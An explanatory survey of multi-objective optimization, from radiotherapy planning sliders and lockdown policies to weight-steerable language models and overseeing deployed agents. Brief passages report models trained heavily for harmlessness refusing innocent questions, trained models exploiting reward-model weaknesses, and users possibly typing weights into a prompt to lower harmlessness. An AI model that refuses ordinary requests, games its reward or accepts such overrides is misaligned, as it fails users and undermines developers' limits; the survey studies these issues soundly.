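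Roijers and colleagues call this kind of problem the decision support scenario. The bus operator could look up the price of a credit each morning, but here nobody can write down the weights even when it is time to choose. Their example is a new railway line that would make a transport system more efficient but obstruct a beautiful view. They grant that an economist could price the view by measuring how much nearby houses lose in value, but they object that this makes people express their preferences in an unnatural way and is even harder for a committee whose members want different things. So the software discards only the options that would not be best under any weights, and people pick from the rest.

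### Adjusting weights or moving sliders

In ordinary planning, a physician prescribes a dose for the tumour and limits for the organs around it. A planner turns these into objectives, and the software finds the plan with the lowest combined cost. *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* (2025) describes what follows as two loops. The planner adjusts the objectives and runs the software again until the plan looks acceptable. Then the physician and a medical physicist review it and may send it back. Fredriksson and Bokrantz (2013) call this adjustment "often a blunt tool" and warn that the best options may go unexplored. (Fredriksson worked for RaySearch, which sells software for the alternative.)

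The alternative is multicriteria optimization. *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization* (Howard, Meara and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in Eclipse, a widely sold planning system. The planner makes one promising plan and selects N objectives to explore. The software then computes 3N + 1 Pareto-optimal plans around the first one and displays a slider for each objective. When the planner moves a slider to lower the dose to a salivary gland, the displayed dose and the ranges left on the other sliders change at once. The planner can also lock an objective so that later moves don't push it past a limit.

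The software averages the stored plans to get the plans between them. Suppose one plan gives a gland 20 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) and the swallowing muscles 50, and another gives them 30 and 40. The plan halfway between gives them 25 and 45. A patient can actually receive those doses, whereas the mine owner could reach such a midpoint only as an average over many runs, by tossing a coin.

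Both methods use scalarization. In *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans*, da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues (2026) aim to compute hundreds of plans while the patient waits, each optimal for a different set of weights. The planner could then move among them without optimizing again after every change. The optimizer still minimizes a single number for each plan, and the planner defers only the choice of weights.

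### What the comparisons found

Craft, Hong and colleagues (2011) ran an early clinical test, reported in *Improved planning time and plan quality through multicriteria optimization for intensity-modulated radiotherapy*. They planned treatment with and without multicriteria optimization for ten patients, five with brain tumours and five with pancreatic cancer. Average planning time fell from 135 minutes to 12 with the new method. Physicians' time rose from 4.8 minutes to 8.6, presumably because they now made trade-offs that planners used to make. A later study of gastric cancer, *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* (2024), reports a smaller reduction in planning time, from a median of 90.8 minutes to 37.3, and a slightly less even dose across the target.

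Physicians have also judged such plans without knowing their origin. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, two oncologists compared dose data for nine patients, and both rated the multicriteria plan above the clinically approved one every time. But the approved plans came from a different company's software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing from a set. Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015) had the same problem in *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners*, which compared novices' multicriteria plans for 20 patients with conventional clinical plans.

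In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) had physicians explore the options themselves for 12 brain and 10 prostate patients. The patients' original plans were also multicriteria plans, so the method stayed the same but the user changed. In blind comparisons, one set of plans was preferred 6 to 3 for the brain patients and the other set 6 to 2 for the prostate patients, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even so, Howard and colleagues cite this study and another as evidence that oncologists choose differently from planners and physicists. For prostate cancer, the oncologists accepted less coverage of the target to spare the rectum.

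Howard and colleagues' own study shows how hard it is to attribute improvements to the sliders. They replanned treatment for ten patients with throat cancer whose clinical plans had missed a dose limit for the swallowing muscles. The average dose fell by 2.0 Gy in the upper and middle muscles, 3.4 Gy in the lower ones and 3.9 Gy in the larynx. The trade-off was a less even dose that followed the shape of the targets less closely. All ten clinical plans had met the coverage goal for the outlying region that needs the lowest dose, but three of the new plans fell slightly short of it.

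These gains may be too small for patients to notice. An earlier trial that cut the dose to the same muscles by 7.5 and 21.4 Gy improved swallowing scores by 7.2 points, less than the intended 10. The new plans also started from the clinical plans, so some of the improvement may come from an extra round of work. The planner used the sliders to follow a fixed order of priority from the earlier trial, starting with the spinal cord and brainstem, then the main targets, then the swallowing muscles. The preferences were therefore set before the planner looked at the options.

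Software can apply fixed priorities without sliders. Voet, Dirkx and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Fully Automated Multicriterial Plan Generation*, used a list of ranked objectives and hard limits to produce one plan for each of 20 head-and-neck patients. When the clinic had to choose between the automatic plan and a planner's manual one, it chose the automatic plan in 97% of cases. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (2026) also reports that a script lowered organ doses in ten head-and-neck cases. The table gives the average reductions compared with clinical plans.

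| Source | What settled the trade-off | Swallowing muscles | Salivary gland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | Planner with sliders | 2.0 and 3.4 Gy | 2.6 Gy |
| Voet and colleagues | Ranked list | 3.3 Gy, with gullet and larynx | No dose figure |
| *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* | Script | 2.0 Gy, whole pharynx | 2.2 Gy |

The patients and clinics differ, so we can't rank the methods from the table. It suggests, though, that better optimization and more consistent work may explain much of the improvement reported in the slider studies. To test whether seeing the options helps, researchers could ask clinicians for their weights first, compute a plan from those weights, and have the same clinicians compare it blind with the plan they reach using sliders. None of these studies did that, and Howard and colleagues say that better decisions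 for individual patients have yet to be shown.

### The plan on the screen and the plan delivered

The clinician doesn't always get the plan she picked. The sliders show an ideal pattern of radiation, but the machine shapes its beams with moving metal leaves that can't reproduce every pattern. In Howard and colleagues' study, average organ doses changed by at most 0.7 Gy, and maximum doses by at most 1.8 Gy, when the software converted the chosen plan into one the machine could deliver. For one patient, the change put the spinal dose over its limit, and the planner had to start again.

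Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool*, had more trouble with RayStation, a competing system. Plan quality often dropped during conversion, and while computing the set, nobody could predict where this would happen, so they added another round of optimization to recover the lost quality. They also cite long computing times and a lack of training as obstacles, and say routine clinical use remains rare in the United States.

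The set can also change from one calculation to the next. Howard and colleagues computed it ten times for one patient with identical settings. The dose limit for the upper and middle swallowing muscles appeared attainable in seven runs and unattainable in three. They suspect a random element in the optimizer. A clinician who trusted one of those three runs would have given up on a limit she could have met, which undermines one of the main reasons for computing a set.

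More objectives make this worse. Howard and colleagues selected 15 objectives, for which the formula gives 46 plans. Trying a high and a low setting of each objective in every combination would take 32,768 plans. They used only nine of the sliders and suggest that fewer objectives would save time.

Someone must also choose the objectives before the plans are computed. *Misconceptions Yield Misleading Results* (2025), a comment based partly on data from RaySearch, disputes an earlier comparison of Eclipse and RayStation because of the objectives it used. One objective for the target nearly duplicated a constraint that every plan already had to satisfy, which left little to trade off. The comment's other correction was to set the goal for the rectum to zero, so that lowering the dose further would always improve that objective. A badly formulated objective can thus keep good plans out of the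 set, and clinicians cannot recover them by moving the sliders.

### Choosing a way out of lockdown

Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022) present a comparable case from reinforcement learning in *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*. Using an epidemic model that had informed Belgian policy makers, they trained an agent to relax the country's first lockdown, starting on 4 May 2020. Each week, the agent decided what share of normal contacts to allow at work, at school and in leisure time. Its two objectives were to keep hospital admissions low and to limit the loss of social contacts, which was a proxy for the burden on society. A second version used infections instead of admissions.

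The Pareto Conditioned Networks method lets the user ask for an outcome instead of entering weights. The network receives the current situation, the totals the user wants and the number of weeks left. After each week, the program subtracts that week's results from the desired totals. For training, it stores the agent's past runs with the totals they achieved, and teaches the network to repeat the actions that led to each total. Because the method doesn't use a weighted sum, it can also find policies that a weighted sum would miss.

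Reymond and colleagues compared the learned policies with 100 policies that each kept one level of restriction throughout. The learned policies beat almost all of them. In the middle of the range, some learned policies avoided more than 20,000 hospital admissions for the same number of lost contacts, mostly by relaxing the rules gradually during the school holidays. At the strict end, each person could lose more than a thousand contacts over four months. The learned policies also came close to the requested totals. On a scale where each objective runs from 0 to 1, they missed by an average of 0.007 in a model without randomness and 0.024 in a model with it.

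Some policies lifted restrictions before the epidemic had died out, and admissions began to climb just as the simulation ended in late August. Their total admissions stayed low only because the totals left out what happened after that. Other policies with similar totals didn't have this problem, but a minister would have needed to see the weekly curves to tell them apart. For this reason, Reymond and colleagues want public health experts to interpret the results carefully. They report no decision-maker who used the learned policies or chose among them, so the study shows that a computer can produce a set of policies to choose from, but not how officials would choose.

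### Helping someone choose

A set with dozens of options and many objectives is hard to search by eye. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes a program for preference elicitation, which means asking a person questions to find out what she wants, that runs after the set is complete. The program uses a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to estimate how much the user would like each option and how uncertain that estimate is. It then shows her the option with the best prospect of beating her current favourite and updates the model from her answer, so she never has to state a weight.

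Zintgraf and colleagues tested several kinds of question. In pairwise comparison, the user compares a new option with the current favourite. In ranking, she inserts each new option into an ordered list, and in clustering she sorts options into groups. With simulated users who had five objectives, ranking generally led to the best choices and pairwise comparison to the worst. The program did better when it started by assuming that the user weighted all objectives equally, but only if it dropped that assumption after the first few questions. The simulated users' utility functions were nonlinear, so keeping the assumption eventually made the results worse.

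For a test with people, Zintgraf and colleagues collected 50 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants compared job offers that differed in salary, days of home working and length of probation, with one minute for each kind of question. All three kinds led to similar choices, and most participants liked ranking best. But to be able to score the answers, the researchers had told participants what to prefer. The experiment therefore measured how well people find a favourite described to them, and can't show whether they would have had one of their own.

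In their last test, which involved real preferences, two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam chose traffic-light settings for one of its busiest areas. A simulator had tried 256 settings, each scored on 11 objectives for delays and queues. The program removed every setting that another one beat, which left 75. Each expert went through these options twice, once by ranking and once by pairwise comparison, and stopped when satisfied. Both found the system useful and preferred ranking. They chose the same setting under ranking but different settings under pairwise comparison.

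At least one expert must therefore have picked two different settings on the same day, depending on the form of the program's questions. The expert may have changed her mind, stopped too early, or never seen the better setting, since the program selects which options to show. With only two people and no measure of their true preferences, these explanations can't be told apart.

### Does a pick reveal weights?

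People who favour a scalar reward argue that if the set of achievable outcomes is convex, any plan the clinician picks is the best one for some set of weights, which software can work out afterwards. Suppose that, starting from her plan, lowering the dose to the salivary gland by 1 Gy would raise the dose to the swallowing muscles by 2 Gy. Then the gland's weight must be twice the muscles' weight, or she would have moved the slider. A choice from a short list only narrows the weights to a range. The operator who chooses morning express shows that a credit is worth between 0.75 and 2.5 minutes to it. Either way, they argue, the person could have supplied suitable weights at the start, and one optimization would have been enough.

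The calculation would work even if the clinician had moved the sliders at random, because every plan on such a surface has weights that make it best. The recovered weights therefore prove that a scalar could have produced the plan, but not that the clinician had that scalar in mind beforehand. To support that conclusion, the weights should also predict her other choices, such as the plan she picks for the next patient, or for the same patient a month later.

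Some evidence suggests that weights do carry over from one patient to another. Huang and colleagues describe a method by Wheeler and others in which clinicians use sliders to choose plans for a small group of prostate patients, and the software uses those choices to set the weights for later patients. Huang and colleagues went further and gave every objective equal weight, without any sliders. Their tool made plans for 41 patients in clinical practice. Dosimetrists spent a median of ten more minutes improving them, and physicians approved the results without asking for a new plan. This supports fixing weights in advance, although the editing also gave dosimetrists a chance to adjust the trade-off after seeing it. Huang and colleagues also chose prostate cancer partly because the anatomy varies little, whereas the achievable reductions varied widely among Howard and colleagues' throat patients.

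Weights carry over less well between clinicians. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer* (2025), two oncologists judged an automatic and a manual plan for each of 16 cases and agreed on 11. In *Automated radiotherapy planning for volumetric modulated arc therapy in lung cancer* (2025), four physicians judged the same 15 pairs. Two preferred the manual plan about a third of the time, and another preferred it once. Neither study used sliders, but any single set of weights would conflict with some of these physicians' preferences. Howard and colleagues also cite a study of head-and-neck plans in which the same person's scores varied between occasions. This variation might be noise around a stable preference, or the person might not have a stable preference.

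Psychologists have studied that second possibility for decades. In the 1980s, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic asked people about two road-safety programmes. One would leave 500 deaths a year and cost $55 million, and the other would leave 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of those asked to choose picked the programme with fewer deaths, which implies that saving 70 lives is worth at least $43 million. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Hardly any of their answers implied a preference for the programme with fewer deaths.

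If a pick revealed weights that people already had, both questions should have led to roughly the same weights. Weights that a clinician states in advance may therefore lead to a plan she wouldn't have picked, which counts against the scalar side. The finding is also a difficulty for the other side, because Roijers and colleagues assume that the user scalarizes in her mind, and Zintgraf and colleagues assume that she has an intrinsic utility function for their questions to uncover. If choosing partly creates the preference, a choice made after seeing the options is different from one made before, but it isn't necessarily better.

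The way software presents the set may then influence the result. Experiments on consumer choice have found that people choose an option more often when it is the middle one offered. Eclipse builds its set around a balanced plan that the planner has made in advance, and planners begin their search there. Some may stay close to that plan only because they started there, though none of the radiotherapy studies described here looked for such an effect.

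## Language models steered by weights after training

A clinician who moves a slider can check the new plan before anyone treats the patient. Several research groups are trying to give language models a similar control, so that people can ask a trained model for more caution or humour without retraining it. Here the policy is the language model, the situation is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and a run is one complete answer.

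The rewards usually come from reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. One might score helpfulness, another harmlessness and a third humour. Under early scalarization, the developer fixes a weight for each score, then trains the language model on the weighted sum, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

Each set of weights then needs its own model. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a separate copy of LLaMA-2-7B, a fairly small model from 2023, for each of eleven ways of weighting two objectives. This took 102 GPU hours (hours on one graphics processor), or about nine per copy.

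### Averaging separately trained models

In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called rewarded soups. The developer trains one expert model for each objective, starting every expert from the same model. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. For a user who wants 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, a program takes 0.7 times each parameter of the helpful expert plus 0.3 times the matching parameter of the harmless one:

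θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

The result is a single model that runs at the normal speed. Training fixes the two experts, and the proportions stay open.

The weakness is that nobody has trained the mixture. A network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters doesn't average the behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies its two parameters outputs 0 with parameters (2, 0) or (0, 2), but 1 with their average, (1, 1). The common starting point presumably helps because the experts then differ only slightly, and small differences are safer to average.

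A later variant, Bone Soups, trains each expert on an uneven mixture of objectives, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and adjusts the merging proportions to compensate. Lee and colleagues found that the method was sensitive to this split. Its range of trade-offs collapsed when the larger share was 60%, the value the original paper had recommended, instead of 70%.

### Telling the model the weights

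The bus operator could train one preference-conditioned policy that took the price of pollution as an input. Lee and colleagues do the same with a language model in their method, MAESTRO. Before each request, the training program draws weights and writes them as a sentence, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." It rewards each answer according to those weights. After training, a user can change the numbers in the sentence. As with the buses, the reward is a single number, but the program has to keep the separate scores to calculate it.

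Lee and colleagues mainly ask which weights the model should train on. They draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter for each objective. With two objectives, if both parameters are 5, most draws are close to equal weights, and if both are 0.5, most are close to one extreme or the other. Of the three fixed distributions they tried, the one concentrated on equal weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness, so a developer can't easily know in advance which one to use.

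MAESTRO therefore changes the distribution of weights during training. It regularly checks which weights go with low scores and makes them more likely in the next batch. It doesn't train only on the worst set of weights, because that set could change abruptly between batches. One possible objection is that a low score doesn't always mean the model could do better. If two objectives conflict sharply, even a model trained only for equal weights may score poorly, and extra training on those weights may achieve little.

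The table compares MAESTRO with four other steerable methods on BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful requests. Rewards-in-Context trains the model on examples labelled with their scores, and the user then asks for the scores she wants. Panacea feeds the weights into small modules added to the model. The last two columns give hypervolume, the area measure used for Deep Sea Treasure, averaged over five training runs.

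| Method | GPU hours | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 |

Hypervolume can hide gaps, as it did with the missing treasures, but MAESTRO also did best when each method was judged at the weights where it scored lowest. Its lowest weighted score on harmlessness and helpfulness was 0.76, against 0.41 for Bone Soups. MAESTRO had almost no advantage at summarizing posts briefly and faithfully. Lee and colleagues point out that the two reward models for that task hardly conflict, so there is little to trade off.

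How much does a user lose by having one model for all weights? Lee and colleagues give a definition that could answer this. Let V*(w) be the best weighted score the model could reach if training served only the weights w, and J(w) the score the steerable model actually gets. The cost is the smallest ε for which

J(w) ≥ V*(w) − ε

holds for every w. They say that MAESTRO matches or beats the eleven dedicated models, for about the cost of training one of them. But they base this on plotted curves, and their tables of results leave the dedicated models out, so ε has no published value.

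They also used no human judges. When they scored the same answers with reward models that weren't used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. On a second set of requests, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness scorer had rewarded these refusals, but the new one penalized them. Changing the weights can't correct the original scorer's mistake, because a user who asks for "100% harmless" gets whatever the scorer counts as harmless.

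### Training the mixture itself

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, combine parameter averaging with training on many weights. They freeze the original model and add one adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each objective. If W₀ is a block of the original parameters, D₁ and D₂ are the adapters' changes to it, and s is a constant, the model in use has

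W(w) = W₀ + s(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

Rewarded soups trains the experts separately and mixes them afterwards. LambdaMix mixes the adapters during training, using a set of weights chosen before the model answers, and then combines the answer's scores with the same weights. Both adapters therefore learn from answers they produced together. The adapters are fixed after training, but the user can still choose any mixture.

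Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix on three tasks: answering sensitive questions helpfully but harmlessly, solving maths problems while following format instructions, and rewriting comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording. For comparison, they trained two sets of five specialists, with each specialist trained for one weighting. The table shows hypervolume for two Qwen models, using the better set of specialists in each case. The prompt-conditioned model receives its weights as text, as MAESTRO does.

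| Task and model | LambdaMix | Five specialists | Prompt-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions, 9B | 0.874 | 0.741 | 0.776 |
| Sensitive questions, 27B | 0.855 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Maths, 9B | 0.810 | 0.695 | 0.522 |
| Maths, 27B | 0.890 | 0.830 | 0.572 |
| Rewriting, 9B | 0.386 | 0.426 | 0.332 |
| Rewriting, 27B | 0.446 | 0.441 | 0.353 |

Surprisingly, the steerable model beats models trained for a single weighting in most rows. Some of this advantage comes from the measure, because Karouzos and Aletras evaluated LambdaMix at eleven settings but had only five specialists, and extra points can increase the measured area but never reduce it. But the 9B model also won a direct comparison on sensitive questions, scoring 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness at equal weights, against 5.04 and 7.75 for the better specialist.

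In a fairer test, they trained a 9B model with the same two adapters as LambdaMix but kept both the mixture and the score weights equal throughout, in effect dedicating it to one weighting. It reached a hypervolume of 0.820, so more than half of LambdaMix's lead over the specialists probably comes from the adapters' design rather than from training on many weights.

The figures for this dedicated model also allow a rough estimate of how much steerability lowers scores. The model's scores hardly changed with the mixture, and to cover that much area it must have averaged at least 7.16 across the two objectives at equal weights. LambdaMix, the steerable model, averaged 7.04, which is lower by at least 0.12 points and perhaps by two or three times that. But its users could move each score over a range of almost two points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so another run could easily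 change the estimate.

The range disappeared when Karouzos and Aletras varied only the mixture or only the score weights during training. In both cases, scores on sensitive questions moved by less than 0.2 points between extremes. The prompt-conditioned 9B model wasn't much more responsive, with ranges of 0.30 and 0.38. Like the collapsed policies in the control tasks, it could be given any weights but behaved nearly the same with all of them.

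This seems to conflict with MAESTRO's success, since MAESTRO also puts its weights in the prompt. But the two studies used different base models and training methods, and the prompt-conditioned model in the second study had no procedure for finding weights on which it performed poorly. It is hard to tell which of these differences matters most.

This evaluation had no human judges either. Reward models scored the sensitive questions, simple rules checked the maths and format, and a program measured how much wording each rewrite kept. Another language model checked whether the rewritten comments still revealed personal details. Karouzos and Aletras warn that a good score from that model doesn't prove that the commenter's details are safe.

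### Combining the outputs

The developer can also combine the experts' outputs without changing their parameters. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In a 2024 method called multi-objective decoding, a program runs one expert for each objective. For each token, it raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results together. It then rescales these products to sum to 1 across all tokens.

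Suppose the helpful expert would start its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, while the harmless expert would start with "Sure" 20% of the time and "Sorry" 80% of the time. With equal weights, the products are √(0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.42 for "Sure" and √(0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.28 for "Sorry", so "Sure" has a probability of 60%. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, that probability falls to 34%. The experts stay fixed after training, but the weights can still change, even in the middle of an answer.

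This rule has a better justification than averaging parameters. Suppose the training penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀ has strength β. The best model for the weights w then gives each complete answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(w · r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the vector of scores. The expert for objective m gives it a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(rₘ(y) / β). If we raise these expert probabilities to the powers wₘ and multiply them, the exponents add up to w · r(y) / β, and π₀ appears once because the weights sum to 1. For complete answers, then, combining perfectly trained experts afterwards gives exactly the model that early scalarization would have produced.

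In practice the program chooses one token at a time and rescales at each step, before the rest of the answer has been generated, so the result is only an approximation. It also has to run all the experts for every token.

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses neither the experts nor any training. It runs one ordinary model several times on the same text, each time with a different instruction, such as "use concise language". If a token has a probability of 0.3 with the instruction and 0.1 without it, the token seems to suit that instruction and scores log(0.3/0.1) ≈ 1.1. *MATO* adds up these scores over the answer so far and uses the total in place of a reward model. Even the objectives aren't fixed in advance, because the user can write a new one at any time.

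MATO then changes the user's weights during the answer so that no objective falls behind. If R̂ₖ is the running score for objective k, its new weight is proportional to

wₖ · exp(−R̂ₖ / τ)

where τ controls how far the weights may move. Suppose a user gives expertise a weight of 0.8 and accessibility 0.2, and their running scores are 2 and 1. With τ = 1, as in the experiments, the new weights are about 0.6 and 0.4. This protects the neglected objective, but a user who deliberately gave accessibility a low weight may not want it protected. A larger τ keeps the weights closer to her choice.

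Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 requests with four preferences each, and had another language model, GPT-4o, grade every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 75% of MATO's answers scored at least 3 on all four preferences, compared with 43% of answers generated without any instructions. Listing the preferences in the prompt, without MATO, raised the figure from 43% to 70%, which is most of the improvement.

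Those requests gave all four preferences equal weight, so they don't test steering. To test it, Luo and colleagues varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 and scored the answers with two reward models. The methods that need training, including a separate model for each weighting, Rewards-in-Context and multi-objective decoding, gave smoother and more evenly spread trade-offs than the training-free methods. The training-free methods had higher overall scores, but most of them responded unevenly to the weights. MATO had the best spread of the training-free methods.

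The trained models' lower scores are odd, because the same two reward models were used to train and grade them. Luo and colleagues suggest that the test requests differed from the training requests, though both came from the same dataset. A model trained for one weighting should be hard to beat on the reward models it was trained with, so the dedicated models may also have been poorly trained. If so, the result doesn't show that steering avoids a loss in performance. Luo and colleagues also saw trained models get high scores for answers with little real content by exploiting weaknesses in the reward models.

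MATO avoids about 144 hours of training for the dedicated models, but it takes 0.16 seconds per token instead of 0.05. A developer with few users might accept the slower speed, while one with millions would probably prefer to train the dedicated models.

### Waiting until the scores are normalized

Scalarization can also happen late within each training step, even when the weights are fixed from the start. The timing matters in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models. The model writes several answers to the same question. The program scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer.

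With several rewards, developers usually add them up before this normalization. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this loses information. Suppose two answers can each earn one point for being correct and one for using the right format. If one answer earns nothing, the normalized scores are the same whether the other earns one point or two. *GDPO* instead normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results.

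| Answer A (correct, format) | Answer B (correct, format) | Advantages, adding first | Advantages, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

If the program adds before normalizing, an answer that is better in both respects is reinforced no more than one that is better in only one. Normalizing first distinguishes the two cases. Some combinations, such as the first and third rows, still give the same result, but in both of those rows B is better than A in exactly one respect.

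Adding the weighted rewards before normalizing can also cancel the weights. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.75 and format 0.25, and two answers differ only in format. Their weighted totals differ by 0.25, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into −0.71 and 0.71, the same values as for two answers that differ only in correctness. Normalizing each reward first gives ±0.18 for a difference in format and ±0.53 for one in correctness. Unlike in the bus example, the order matters here even for a weighted sum, because dividing by a standard deviation isn't linear.

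Liu and colleagues compared the two orders on several tasks. When they trained a small Qwen model to use software tools, normalizing first raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. On competition maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 50.2% to 53.1%, and the share of its answers that were too long fell from 2.1% to 0.2%. The scores in these tests came from reference answers and simple rules.

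Lost distinctions are probably only part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues also tried adding the rewards first without dividing by the standard deviation, which does separate the first two rows of the table, but the resulting model scored 0% on the required format. In that task, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, notes that when rewards are added first, those that vary most can dominate the total. Normalizing them separately prevents this.

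The benefit also depends on the task. Karouzos and Aletras trained LambdaMix with and without separate normalization. Separate normalization increased the hypervolume for all four models on sensitive questions, for two of the four on maths, and for neither of the two on rewriting. They observe that it makes the exchange rate between objectives vary from one group of answers to the next, so training no longer maximizes any fixed weighted sum of the original scores.

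Liu and colleagues' method still requires the developer to choose the weights before training, and changing them didn't reliably change the behaviour. When the researchers reduced the weight on keeping maths answers short from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly moved, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. The weights worked more predictably after the researchers changed the reward so that a short answer earned its point only if it was also correct. Normalizing first can make training better, but it still produces a single model with a built-in trade-off and gives users no more choice than before.

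### Who sets the weights?

These experiments all used research models, so they don't show whether any deployed assistant lets its users set such weights. Steerable training would be useful to a developer even if no assistant offered users that control. After one training run, the developer can compare eleven trade-offs, read sample answers from each, and choose one for release. If the choice turns out badly, the developer can change the weights without retraining.

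For users, however, a steerable model whose weights the developer locks before release is much the same as a model trained on those weights. The developer still chooses the trade-off, though after training instead of before it, and users can't see the alternatives.

Developers have good reasons not to let users set all the weights. Lee and colleagues illustrate their prompt format with a question about making a bomb, and a user who asked that question would have reason to set the weight on harmlessness to zero. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful answers and restricting them where necessary. A developer could, for example, require a weight of at least 0.5 on harmlessness and let users choose above that. The method affects how easy such a limit is to enforce. The developer's software sets the mixture of adapters, but if the weights are in the prompt, a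 user might be able to type in different ones.

Users would also need to know how a weight affects a particular answer, but the experiments mostly report averages over many requests. Karouzos and Aletras give one example, a request for manipulation techniques used in marketing. As the weight on helpfulness went from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8. By that score, a user who turned harmlessness all the way down would have received a less harmful answer than one who left it in the middle.

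Unlike the clinicians with their sliders, a user who types "70% helpful" has to state weights before seeing any results. A chat program could come closer to the sliders by answering the same question at three or four settings and letting the user pick an answer, but none of these studies asked people to choose this way.

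## Inspecting and adjusting a deployed agent

Developers can't test an agent in every situation it will meet after release. Vamplew and colleagues therefore argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that people should keep checking the agent while it is in use and be able to change it. They propose a review-and-adjust cycle based on a scenario that Hayes and colleagues described.

The cycle begins when the agent learns a coverage set. Someone selects one policy from the set, the agent executes it, and an overseer reviews the outcome after an incident or at a regular inspection. The repair depends on what the review finds. The table illustrates this with an invented factory.

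| Finding | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People dislike the trade-off | Select another policy, without retraining | The line runs fast and spoils more goods than the owner will accept |
| An estimate was wrong or very uncertain | Train the agent further on the same objectives | The agent expected to spoil 2% of goods and spoiled 9% |
| An objective is missing | Change the system, then train it again | The line keeps the neighbours awake, and nobody had measured noise |

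Only the first repair depends on deferred scalarization, because it needs a coverage set to select from. The set may also help a little with the third repair. While the engineers add noise level as an objective, the owner can measure how loud the agent is under each stored policy and run the quietest one that still performs acceptably.

### A parrot in the factory

Sometimes the agent should ask for help before anything has gone wrong. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. The agent in charge correctly identifies it as an animal, but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. It should refer the decision to a responsible person, or try to shut down safely if it can't reach one. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the agent has no time for either. It has to act at once and report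 what it did, so that people can review whether they would have wanted it.

The agent would use "probabilistic methods", which the paper doesn't specify, to notice that a trade-off is unfamiliar. It could simply keep a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. Suppose that shutting down loses 200 units of production, and that continuing to run has a 30% chance of injuring the parrot. If an injury counts as much as k lost units, the expected loss from continuing is 0.3k, so shutting down is better when k is above about 667. The agent may have learned from its owner's past decisions only that k is between 100 and 2,000. The better action depends on where k falls in that range, so the agent should ask. If the range were 1,000 to 2,000, it could shut down without asking.

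An agent whose designer had fixed k at 500 would estimate the cost of continuing at 150 and keep the line running. It might be uncertain how likely an injury was, but it couldn't represent any uncertainty about the value of k.

This method only works if animal safety is already one of the objectives. Otherwise, the agent might treat the parrot as a minor obstruction. Someone also has to decide in advance that shutting down is the safe fallback, which it is in many factories but wouldn't be for a hospital ventilator.

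### What each objective contributed

To pick the right repair, an overseer needs to know why the agent acted as it did. Vamplew and colleagues say that a single-objective system can report only what situation it perceived and that its action maximized its reward. They argue that a multi-objective agent can report the trade-off it made and what other trade-offs would have produced.

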